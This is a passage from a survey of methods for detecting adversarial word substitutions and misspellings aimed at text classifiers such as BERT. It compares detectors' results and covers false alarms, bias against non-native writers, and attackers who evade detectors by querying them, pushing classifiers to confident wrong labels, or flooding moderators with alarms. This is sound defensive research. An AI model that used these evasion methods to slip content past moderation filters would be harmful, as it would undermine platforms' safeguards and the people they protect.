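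Their faster detector, GradMLMD, uses gradients to predict which words matter. The HotFlip attack described earlier uses the same mathematics to choose its edits. If L is the classifier's loss for the label it has just given and e is the embedding of a word, then

importance of the word = ‖∂L/∂e‖

A word's importance is high if a small change to its embedding would strongly affect the loss. One backward pass through the network computes the importance of every word at once. GradMLMD then tests only the 30% of words with the highest importance.

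| Detector, for a 200-word text | Language-model calls | Classifier calls | Gradient passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLMD, three guesses | 200 | 600 | 0 |
| GradMLMD, three guesses | 60 | 180 | 1 |
| GradMLMD, one guess | 60 | 60 | 1 |

In the line about old-form moviemaking, 30% of five words is 1.5, which rounds up to two. If the detector uses the gradients to pick "Old-form" and "beast", it classifies six altered versions instead of 15 but finds all four changes. The formula still divides by 15, counting the skipped replacements as no change, so the score is again 0.27.

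GradMLMD's F1 was usually higher than MLMD's or within half a point of it. It was noticeably lower in five of the 48 combinations, including by 1.1 points for PWWS and the recurrent network on news. Using one guess instead of three lowered the scores slightly. Using more than three also lowered them, probably because the less likely guesses fit the text poorly and add noise.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 86% of the words the gradients ruled out were unimportant according to the full test. At least 70% of all words were unimportant by this standard, so a random selection would have been right about 70% of the time. The gradients therefore helped, but by less than the 86% figure suggests.

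The shortcut, GradMLMD, also needs access to the classifier's weights, while MLMD needs only the labels. A company that rents a classifier from a provider could therefore use MLMD but not GradMLMD, and would have to pay for 600 extra classifications for each 200-word text.

### Rare words and sudden drops in confidence

Other detectors also change a text and compare the classifier's answers, but they make different assumptions about what an attacker does.

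Mozes and colleagues proposed FGWS in 2021 on the assumption that attacks tend to use words that are rare in the classifier's training data. FGWS replaces every word below a chosen frequency with a more common synonym and compares the classifier's output before and after. This takes only one extra classification, whatever the length of the text.

Zhang and colleagues did not apply FGWS to texts from TextBugger or DeepWordBug because it couldn't find synonyms for some of the damaged words. "Beuatiful" is rare, but a thesaurus has no entry for it. FGWS could look up a look-alike word such as "beast", but replacing it with a synonym such as "animal" or "brute" would not restore "best". FGWS wouldn't replace a look-alike that is a common word, such as "now" for "not".

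WDR is based on the assumption that hiding a word changes the classifier's scores differently if the text has been altered. It hides one word at a time, records how the score for each label changes, and gives these changes to a second classifier trained to recognize altered texts. This takes about one classification per word, or 200 in the example above. Unlike MLMD, WDR leaves the gap empty, so it needs no language model.

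GRADMASK uses gradients to find the most important words and hides several at once. It is based on the assumption that this sharply lowers the classifier's confidence when the text has been altered. Zhang and colleagues compared all three methods with MLMD. The table gives F1 scores for BERT on news.

| Detector | PWWS | TextFooler | TextBugger | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS | 0.885 | 0.868 | not tested | not tested |
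| WDR | 0.959 | 0.971 | 0.934 | 0.903 |
| GRADMASK | 0.955 | 0.969 | 0.907 | 0.903 |
| MLMD | 0.961 | 0.985 | 0.950 | 0.940 |

MLMD's lead is small for word replacements and larger for misspellings. But WDR slightly outperformed it against PWWS and TextFooler on long reviews with BERT, and FGWS slightly outperformed it against PWWS on short reviews with the recurrent network. FGWS may do well against PWWS because both take their synonyms from WordNet, so FGWS can often reverse the attack's replacements.

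GRADMASK did much worse with the two older networks. With the convolutional network on news, its F1 against DeepWordBug was only 0.757, compared with MLMD's 0.957. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these networks give moderate scores even to ordinary texts, which leaves less room for confidence to fall. Operators may therefore need to retest a detector that works well with one classifier before using it with another.

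### Replacing many words at once

Synonym attacks usually replace several words, and no single replacement would change the label. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (Wang, Xiong and He, 2022) suggests that the replacements reinforce one another, so a defence can disrupt their combined effect without knowing which words the attacker chose.

To test the idea, researchers took 1,000 news items that a convolutional network had classified correctly and altered them with TextFooler. They then hid words at random in both versions. With 40% of the words hidden, the network still classified more than 90% of the unaltered items correctly, and it returned to the correct label for half of the altered ones. Replacing words with random synonyms worked better than hiding them, because the text kept more of its meaning.

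Their detector makes 25 versions of each text. In each one, it replaces 60% of the words with randomly chosen synonyms, or 80% in long film reviews, and leaves the most common words alone. If f(xᵢ) is the list of label scores for version i, then

voted label = the label with the highest total in f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(x₂₅)

The detector flags the text if the voted label differs from the original one, and returns the voted label as a correction. It needs 25 extra classifications regardless of the text's length. Accuracy improved as the number of versions increased to about ten and then levelled off, so fewer than 25 would probably be enough.

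One of the printed examples is a news item about a security flaw in web browsers. The classifier was 99.0% confident that the original belonged to science and technology. After TextFooler's changes, it chose world news, with only 54.2% confidence. The vote across 25 versions chose science and technology with 93.6%. Some of the random synonyms were absurd, including one that turned "puts users at risk" into "blue users at risk", but a bad replacement in one version has little effect on the total.

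The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent on unaltered texts and on texts attacked by TextFooler.

| Texts | Unaltered, no defence | Unaltered, vote | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, four topics | 94.9 | 94.6 | 61.3 | 92.5 |
| Long film reviews | 91.9 | 92.1 | 9.5 | 89.1 |
| Questions and answers, ten topics | 76.7 | 75.8 | 17.9 | 71.6 |

The vote protected BERT better than FGWS or DISP did on all three collections, but Wang and colleagues tested only synonym attacks. Like FGWS, the method is weak against misspellings, because a misspelled word usually has no synonyms to replace it with. The method can still replace other words, which may restore the label.

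The small changes in accuracy on unaltered texts don't show how many false alarms the detector raised. If the vote corrects as many mistakes as it introduces, accuracy stays the same however many unaltered texts the detector flagged.

### Looking for thinly populated regions

*Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to detect altered texts without replacing any words. BERT turns each text into a list of 768 numbers just before it computes the label scores. Texts with the same label tend to have similar lists and so form a cluster. Yoo and colleagues assume that altered texts fall in the sparse regions outside these clusters.

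Their method first compresses each list to 100 numbers that keep most of the variation between texts. It then describes each label's cluster by its centre μ and a table Σ of how the numbers vary together. If z is the compressed list for a new text, its density under the label that BERT gave it is proportional to

exp(−½ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

With a single number instead of 100, this is the bell curve. A text one standard deviation from the centre has 61% of the density at the centre, while a text four standard deviations away has 0.03%. The detector flags texts with low density.

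A few unusual training texts can stretch the estimated cluster until altered texts appear to belong to it. The method therefore estimates the centre and spread from only the most tightly grouped half or so of the training texts, which is why it is called robust density estimation. The estimation takes about 25 seconds, is done only once, and needs no altered texts. Checking a text then takes little longer than classifying it.

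Yoo and colleagues compared it with FGWS and with GPT-2's perplexity for the whole text, a measure of fluency. The table shows the percentage of altered texts that each method detected at a false-positive rate of 10%, with BERT as the classifier.

| Texts and attack | Perplexity | FGWS | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reviews, TextFooler | 48.7 | 84.6 | 96.6 |
| Long reviews, PWWS | 37.8 | 88.2 | 87.8 |
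| Long reviews, BAE | 27.0 | 62.1 | 93.8 |
| News, TextFooler | 75.7 | 82.4 | 95.8 |
| News, PWWS | 70.8 | 91.0 | 88.7 |
| News, BAE | 31.2 | 64.3 | 96.6 |
| Short reviews, TextFooler | 31.7 | 60.8 | 66.1 |
| Short reviews, PWWS | 29.2 | 79.9 | 54.3 |
| Short reviews, BAE | 22.2 | 34.7 | 48.0 |

Fluency was the weakest signal in every row, even with a generous false-positive rate of 10%. It was especially poor against BAE, whose replacements fit their context better because they come from a masked language model. FGWS also did much worse against BAE than against PWWS, presumably because a language model tends to suggest common words. The density method detected more than 90% of BAE's changes to long reviews and news, so the changes were evidently detectable in BERT's internal numbers even when the texts read fairly naturally.

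All three methods did worse on short reviews against every attack, although FGWS still found four fifths of the texts altered by PWWS. Yoo and colleagues suspect that the texts' short length caused the decline.

They also tested the method on misspellings from Pruthi and colleagues' attack. On long reviews with BERT, its AUC was 0.910 for these misspellings and 0.977 for TextFooler. The method uses no language-model guesses, and misspellings were still somewhat harder for it to detect, so poor guesses can't fully explain MLMD's lower scores.

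### Unnatural texts or undecided classifiers

Zhang and colleagues explain MLMD's success with the off-manifold conjecture. According to this conjecture, natural texts lie on a surface, called a manifold, in a much larger space of possible inputs, and adversarial examples lie off it. On this view, a masked language model has learned the shape of the surface, so replacing words with its guesses moves an altered text back onto the surface. An unaltered text is already on it and should keep its label.

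But MLMD's score measures how often the label changes, not how natural the text is. The label changes more often when the text is close to the decision boundary, so a clumsy text with overwhelming evidence for one label would score near zero, and a well-written review with mixed opinions could score high.

One of their experiments helps separate the two explanations. They removed the language model from GradMLMD and left a blank in place of each hidden word. A text with a blank in it is not natural, so detection should have collapsed if the return to natural text were essential. For BERT on news, F1 fell from 0.962 to 0.905 for PWWS, from 0.981 to 0.950 for TextFooler, and by four or five points for the two misspelling attacks. The language model helps, but most of the signal remains without it, which suggests that labels close to the boundary explain much of the result.

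Altered texts are often close to the boundary because attack programs stop as soon as the label changes. The browser item, which the classifier mislabelled with 54.2% confidence, is typical of what such a program would produce. The density method probably benefits from this too, since a text between two labels lies outside the centre of both clusters. Its scores fell when Yoo and colleagues let attacks continue until the classifier was confident in the wrong label.

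### When several words support the wrong label

A test that replaces one word at a time works only if a single replacement can change the label back. It can fail on texts like Song and Shmatikov's altered review of *On Guard!*, where six changed words lowered the classifier's total of word weights to −2.6. Restoring an average one of the six would raise the total by only about 0.8, to −1.8, which still gives "positive" a probability of 14%. The label would stay the same, so the stability test would count no label changes.

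Replacing a word can still expose an attack when the classifier is highly confident in the wrong label. HotFlip made a classifier 95% confident in the wrong topic by changing one letter of "mood". Only one word had changed, so replacing it with a good guess would probably restore the original label.

Altered words can also mislead the language model. If a review contains both "junk" and "mess", hiding only "junk" makes the model more likely to predict negative words for the gap, because it can still use "mess" as context. Hiding both at once would avoid this, but would leave the model less context for each prediction. Zhang and colleagues give this loss of context as a reason why GRADMASK, which hides several words together, usually performed worse than GradMLMD even after they added a language model to it.

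Replacing words with random synonyms can undo several changes at once, which helps against synonym attacks. In the browser item, TextFooler had replaced "features" with "hallmarks", and some of the 25 versions changed it back. But a look-alike word has the wrong meaning, so replacing it with a synonym tends to preserve the damage. Synonyms of "junk", for example, include "rubbish" and "trash" but not "fun". MLMD is better suited to look-alikes in this respect because it predicts a word from the context without using the altered word. None of these studies tested look-alike words separately, so the size of the difference is unknown.

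### Genuine texts that depend on one word

Many texts that nobody has tampered with also have labels that depend on a single word. In "My reaction in a word: disappointment", only the last word expresses an opinion. If a language model's three guesses for it were all positive, three of the classifier's 18 answers would change, for a score of 0.17. Replacing "not" with "definitely" in "I would not watch it again" also reverses the meaning. The classifier would be right to change its label in both cases, but the detector would count the change as evidence of tampering.

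The score depends heavily on the length of the text. If all three guesses for one word change the label, that word adds 3/18 to the score of a six-word text but only 3/645 to that of a 215-word review. Longer reviews also tend to repeat their opinion, so replacing a single word is less likely to change the label. These two effects probably explain much of the gap between MLMD's results on long and short reviews, including the estimated false-positive rate of 38%.

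False alarms of this kind can still be useful, because a classifier is more likely to be wrong about texts near its decision boundary. When Wang and colleagues applied their vote to unaltered questions and answers, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 76.0%, so the vote must have corrected more mistakes than it introduced. An operator who sends flagged texts to a moderator would therefore catch some errors that no attacker caused, but rejecting those texts automatically would block legitimate users who expressed an opinion in a single word.

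## How far the reported detection rates can be trusted

Researchers tested most of the detectors described above on collections in which about half of the texts were altered, and the attack programs were usually not designed to evade the detector. Conditions are harder for a mail provider or social network, because altered texts are probably rare there, honest users make mistakes too, and attackers can learn how the filter behaves.

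### When few texts are altered

Suppose that a detector catches 95% of altered texts and wrongly flags 5% of unaltered ones, and that one text in a thousand is altered. Out of 100,000 texts, it flags 95 of the 100 altered ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 unaltered ones. Only 95 of its 5,090 flags, or about 2%, are right. If r is the share of texts that are altered, d the detection rate and q the false-positive rate, then

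precision = d × r / (d × r + q × (1 − r))

| Share of texts altered | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% |

The detector is the same in every row. If one text in a thousand is altered, the detector's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of its flags to be right. RAPID's reported rate is about 2%, roughly twenty times too high.

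Yoo and colleagues measured this effect with a stricter version of TextFooler, which allows only replacements very close in meaning and therefore seldom succeeds. One test on long film reviews had about one altered text for every nine unaltered ones. Their density method still found 98.8% of the altered reviews at a false-positive rate of 10%, the same as in a balanced test, but its F1 fell from 95.0% to 73.7%. On news, where the attack succeeded even less often, F1 fell from 95.4% to 47.4%, which implies that less than a third of the texts it flagged had been altered.

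None of these studies measured how often people alter texts on a real platform. The share of altered texts probably varies a lot, since a spam campaign can raise it within hours. An operator therefore can't rely on a single precision figure.

The usual test collections also leave out attacks that failed to change the label. When Yoo and colleagues included these failures, their method's scores hardly changed for TextFooler and PWWS, which nearly always succeed, but dropped sharply for BAE and the stricter version of TextFooler. Missing a failed attack is often harmless, because the label is still right and the text may be almost identical to the original. Such misses matter more to a company that wants to know what genuine customers think, because the altered reviews still count toward its totals.

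### Honest mistakes

Ordinary typos often have the same form as deliberate changes. *Parallel Spell-Checking Algorithm Based on Yahoo! N-Grams Dataset* (2012) cites experiments in which between 70% and 95% of misspellings contained a single error, and Pruthi and colleagues' simplest attack also makes a single edit. Some of the disguises that Facebook's researchers collected, such as letters from neighbouring keys, are also everyday typing errors.

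Accidental typing errors also produce look-alike words. *A Robust Text Processing Technique Applied to Lexical Error Recovery* describes how Peterson generated every possible single-error mistyping of 369,546 words. With 26 letters, a hyphen and an apostrophe available, a word of n letters has 57n + 27 such mistypings, or 255 for a four-letter word. The short words that most easily turn into other words are also the most common. Taking this into account, Peterson estimated that up to 16% of single typing errors in running text produce another real word. The estimate is rough, because it assumes that people insert, delete, replace and swap letters equally often. But it means that a context filter will regularly flag accidental errors such as "form" for "from", which are useful to catch when proofreading but count as false alarms in an attack detector.

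There seems to be no reliable figure for the share of real texts that contain typos. *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer* (2021) extracted 195,000 pairs of a typo and its correction from 94 million search queries, but these counts don't give a typo rate because the pairs were heavily filtered. A pair was kept only if the same user had typed both versions close together, they differed by one edit, and the correct version was at least 15 times as popular. Typos made up entirely of known words were also rejected, which excludes look-alikes. Even a modest typo rate would matter. If one honest text in ten contains a typo and a filter flags half of those texts, typos alone produce a false-positive rate of 5%.

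Some people make more of these errors than others, and Sperduti and Moreo note that people may also misspell words on purpose to represent a dialect or express a group identity. No published study appears to have tested whether context filters or stability tests flag dyslexic writers, non-native writers or dialect speakers more often than others.

The nearest evidence on how a context filter would affect non-native writers comes from detectors of AI-written text. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) reports that non-native writers vary their wording less, which makes their essays more predictable (lower in perplexity) and leads detectors to misclassify them as AI-written. According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), one of the seven detectors in that study flagged nearly 98% of essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL,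 an English test for foreign learners. A context filter instead flags words for being too unpredictable, so the finding, taken at face value, suggests that it would flag non-native writers less often than native ones.

In Czech, *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that non-native writers' essays were less predictable on average than native writers'. Even where their essays are more predictable, a context filter could still flag them more often, because it reacts to single words, while perplexity describes a whole text. Suppose one writer's 50 words each have an improbability score of 5, and another writer has 49 words that score 4 and one wrongly chosen word that scores 18. The second text is more predictable on average, at 4.3, but a filter with a threshold of 12 would flag only that text.

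*Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) warns that a low overall false-positive rate can hide such differences. If a filter wrongly flags 21% of texts by a group that writes 5% of all texts, and 1% of everyone else's, its overall rate is only 2%. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares a detector's output for a non-native writer's document before and after professional editing, so the author and content stay the same and only the language changes. The same design could also measure the problem for context filters.

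### Attackers who know about the detector

In most tests, the attack program targets only the classifier, and the detector then examines the altered text. Wang and colleagues, who designed the vote across random synonyms, also ran a harder test in which five attack programs could query the detector and classifier together. They used news items and a convolutional network. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, after the defence corrected the texts it flagged.

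| Defence | Attacker ignores the defence | Attacker can query the defence |
|---|---|---|
| FGWS | 77.1 | 47.6 |
| Vote across random synonyms | 86.0 | 84.8 |

Without a defence, the network's average accuracy was between 37% and 39%, a range given because two of the printed tables differ. FGWS therefore lost most of its benefit once attackers could query it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attack programs chose common words, since FGWS replaces only rare ones.

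Wang and colleagues attribute their method's success to its randomness. The synonyms differ on every run, so an attack program can't distinguish a score change caused by its latest edit from one caused by chance. This explanation is plausible, but they tested only one network on one collection of texts, and the five attack programs were not designed to attack a random defence. A program that repeated each query and averaged the results could remove some of the noise.

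A defence can look strong because existing attack programs are badly suited to it. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared eleven existing ways of making a classifier itself harder to fool. One of them, SAFER, also classifies many versions of a text, with random synonyms swapped in. Its accuracy on news under attack by TextFooler was 78.6% when it counted one vote per version, but 31.8% when it averaged the scores. Vote counts are often nearly unanimous, so a small edit leaves them unchanged and the attack program can't tell which edits are helping. Wang and colleagues' method adds up scores instead of counting votes, so it may not have this problem.

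Yoo and colleagues tested their density method against an attacker who knows roughly how it works. This attacker keeps replacing words after the label changes, until the classifier is more than 90% confident in the wrong label, which moves the text into the middle of the wrong cluster. When TextFooler altered long reviews and BERT was the classifier, the method's AUC fell from 97.7% to 94.7%. Adjusting BERT with 80 altered texts that the detector had caught earlier raised the AUC to 95.6%.

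The extra changes made the texts slightly easier for other methods to detect. The AUC rose from 87.1% to 87.9% for FGWS and from 76.9% to 79.0% for GPT-2's perplexity. Yoo and colleagues say that an attacker with full access to the model can evade the density method completely, but only by producing clumsier text with more grammatical errors. They also cite Carlini and Wagner, who showed in 2017 that in image recognition, attackers with partial knowledge of a detector can easily defeat it.

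### Raising alarms on purpose

An attacker can also try to make the detector useless by setting it off repeatedly. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) considers a platform that automatically rejects some posts and runs a detector on the rest, with a human moderator reviewing any post the detector flags. The attack adds words that trigger the detector but leave the classifier's label correct. Moderators who keep seeing alarms on correctly labelled posts may stop trusting the detector or switch it off.

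Rusert tested the detectors FGWS, WDR and UAPAD. UAPAD slightly disturbs a text's embeddings and checks whether the label changes. The table shows the share of texts that each detector flagged before and after the attack. These shares are calculated from each detector's printed accuracy and averaged over three classifiers.

| Detector | News | Long film reviews | Short film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
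| FGWS | 17% → 65% | 11% → 82% | 16% → 86% |
| WDR | 13% → 39% | 14% → 34% | 34% → 88% |
| UAPAD | 13% → 58% | 23% → 44% | 25% → 74% |

The paper's own "false positive rates" are lower, but nearly all of them match the increase caused by the attack rather than the total share flagged. The classifiers' accuracy rose by 3 to 8 points on average, because the attack rejects any word that would make the classifier wrong. Short texts were the most vulnerable, probably because one added word changes them more.

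These detectors flagged between 11% and 34% of unaltered texts (the figures before the arrows). At those rates, if one text in a thousand were altered, at least 99 out of 100 flags would be wrong.

Whether a RedHerring alarm is false depends on what the detector is for. Someone did alter the text, so a detector of altered texts is right to flag it. Rusert counts the flag as an error because the classifier's label is correct and the moderator has nothing to fix. In a small test with 40 texts of each kind, three people saw each text with the classifier's and the detector's answers and decided whether an attack was taking place. They agreed with the detector on 41% of the RedHerring texts, 67% of the texts altered by PWWS and 87% of the unaltered ones, but agreed with one another only moderately.

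Rusert proposes acting on a flag only when the classifier's confidence is below a threshold, since ordinary attacks tend to lower that confidence and RedHerring doesn't. With a threshold of about 0.9, the share of RedHerring news items that FGWS correctly let through rose from 34.9% to 82.6%, but its detection of PWWS's changes fell from 96.8% to 88.9%. This method requires no retraining. Retraining WDR on RedHerring texts helped much less, and the retrained detector still flagged more than 80% of RedHerring's short reviews.

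With a threshold of 0.9, however, the remedy would ignore flags on the texts produced by Yoo and colleagues' persistent attacker, which stops only when the classifier is more than 90% confident in the wrong label. Raising the threshold would catch more of these texts but would let RedHerring cause more alarms. An operator can make both attacks harder by keeping the models' confidence scores secret, since RedHerring uses the scores of both the classifier and the detector.

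### Attacks that the defender has not seen

Li and colleagues' comparison shows how much a defence can depend on knowing the attacker's list of synonyms. Several defences use such a list. DNE and ASCC, for example, train the classifier to give the same answer anywhere in the region between a word's embedding and those of its synonyms. Earlier researchers had often given the attacker and the defender the same list. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent on news attacked by TextFooler.

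| Defence | Same list as the attacker | Different list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| SAFER | 46.6 | 31.8 |
| DNE | 44.9 | 28.7 |
| ASCC | 39.0 | 28.2 |

Each defence lost more than half of its benefit when the attacker's and defender's synonym lists differed, even though about 70% of the words in the defender's list also appeared in the attacker's. For those shared words, the attacker's list included 73% of the defender's synonyms. These defences are hardened classifiers, not filters, but the filter FGWS has the same kind of advantage from shared synonyms against the PWWS attack.

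The best defence also depends on the attack. Li and colleagues' own method, FreeLB++, trains the classifier on embeddings shifted in the most harmful direction and needs no synonym list. On news, it was the best defence against TextFooler, with 51.5% accuracy. Against BERT-Attack, which takes its replacements from a language model, its accuracy was 41.8%, while a method that hides words at random reached 49.5%.

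In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested defences on hate speech, rumours and extremist posts, which are closer to what a platform has to moderate. They assume that attackers know the details of the system but that the defender doesn't know which attack to expect. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on the rumour collection, for four programs that change letters, words, whole sentences or a mixture of these.

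| Defence | Letters | Words | Sentences | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 56.9 | 58.3 | 43.6 | 75.0 |
| Filter that detects and restores | 31.8 | 30.2 | 33.5 | 41.2 |
| Language model cleans the text | 19.4 | 21.0 | 19.8 | 34.5 |
| Average over rewordings, one classifier | 16.0 | 16.4 | 23.3 | 31.9 |
| Average over rewordings, five classifiers | 12.1 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

The last two rows are for Chai and colleagues' own framework. A large language model rewords the text several times, the classifier scores the original and each rewording, and the system averages the scores. Suppose a disguised rumour scores only 0.2, where anything above 0.5 counts as a rumour, but four rewordings score 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 and 0.75. The average is 0.7, so the system still catches it. This resembles a stability test, except that it rewrites whole sentences and uses the average as the answer instead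 of raising an alarm.

The highest figure in each row matters most, because an attacker can choose the program that works best. By that standard, the filter reduced the success rate from 75% to 41%. Chai and colleagues argue that filters are generally less effective than improving the classifier itself, since filters look for certain patterns, which attackers can avoid. Their results for a single BERT classifier don't fit this well, because the filter beat all eight of the training-based defences they compared it with, on each of the four attacks. The best of the eight let 57% of the mixed attacks through.

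Chai and colleagues then trained a more elaborate version of their system on altered texts from three of the programs. Attacks by those programs succeeded against it about 10.6% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the fourth program, which it had not seen. The small difference is encouraging, and part of it may reflect the fourth program's strength, since it was also the most successful against BERT alone. But the fourth program mixes changes to letters, words and sentences, so only its way of choosing and combining them was new to the system. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the system would handle a new kind of change.

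### What to do with a flag

The cost of an error depends on what the operator does next.

| Response | After a false alarm | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the text | An honest user loses a message or post | Collecting opinions from many texts |
| Repair it and classify again | A correct label may become wrong | Repairs that rarely change an unaltered text's label |
| Send it to a person | A moderator loses time | Few flags, or serious consequences |

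Yoo and colleagues argue for rejecting reviews flagged as altered when a company analyses reviews to learn what its customers think. An altered review reflects the attacker's aims, so it can distort the result even if the classifier labels it correctly. Losing some genuine reviews to false alarms does little damage if the false alarms are spread evenly, but it biases the result if they fall mostly on one group of writers.

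Rejecting flagged posts is much harder to justify on a social network. In the example at the start of this section, there were about 53 false alarms for every correct flag, so rejecting every flagged post makes sense only if letting an altered post through does at least 53 times as much harm as blocking an honest one. That may be true for posts with malware links, but it is very unlikely for posts that beg for likes.

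Repair needs no staff, and the operator can limit its side effects by using the repaired copy only for classification and showing readers the original. Readers then don't see a bad guess, but it can still produce a wrong label, as when DISP replaced "disapponitment" with "that".

False alarms can overwhelm human review, even though it seems the safest option. If a platform ran the same detector on a million posts a day, one in a thousand of them altered, it would get about 50,900 flags. Checking them at 30 seconds each would take 424 hours, a full day's work for 53 people. The flagged posts would include 950 altered ones, but Rusert's small test suggests that people would not recognize all of them. Repairing flagged posts before review would shorten the queue. If moderators saw only the posts whose label changed after repair, most posts with harmless typos should not reach them.

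### One layer among several

Using a filter alongside other defences can help because they have different weaknesses. A context filter can find some of the real words that a spell checker misses, and the attacker who evaded Yoo and colleagues' density method became slightly easier for FGWS to detect. Requiring two detectors to agree also reduces false alarms. If each catches 95% of altered texts and wrongly flags 5% of the others, and their errors are independent, both flag 90% of altered texts and 0.25% of unaltered ones. If one text in a thousand is altered, requiring agreement raises the share of flags that are correct from 2% to 27%.

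Real detectors won't do as well, because their errors are not independent. Short texts, unusual names and texts that depend on one word cause trouble for several kinds of detector at once. Requiring both detectors to agree also means an attacker has to evade only one of them. If the operator acts when either detector flags a text, the attacker has to evade both, but the operator gets false alarms from both.

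A more modest case for filters is that they mainly increase the number of queries an attack needs. Li and colleagues counted queries for hardened classifiers, but the same reasoning applies to filters. On long film reviews, TextBugger sent undefended BERT an average of 439 queries per review and succeeded 94% of the time. Against SAFER, it sent 2,372 and succeeded 58% of the time. That is roughly 465 queries per success without the defence and 4,100 with it, about nine times as many. The increase can be much smaller. With RoBERTa as the classifier, the average rose only from 625 queries to 786 for an attacker who kept going to evade Yoo and colleagues' density method.

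How much this deters an attacker depends on how hard it is to make each query. On a social network, each query may be a real post, and the platform can limit or block accounts that post hundreds of near-identical messages. Someone who disguises words by hand can't make thousands of attempts anyway, so a filter may stop them even if a search program could defeat it. But an attacker who can download the classifier and the filter can easily run 4,000 queries and post only the version that works.
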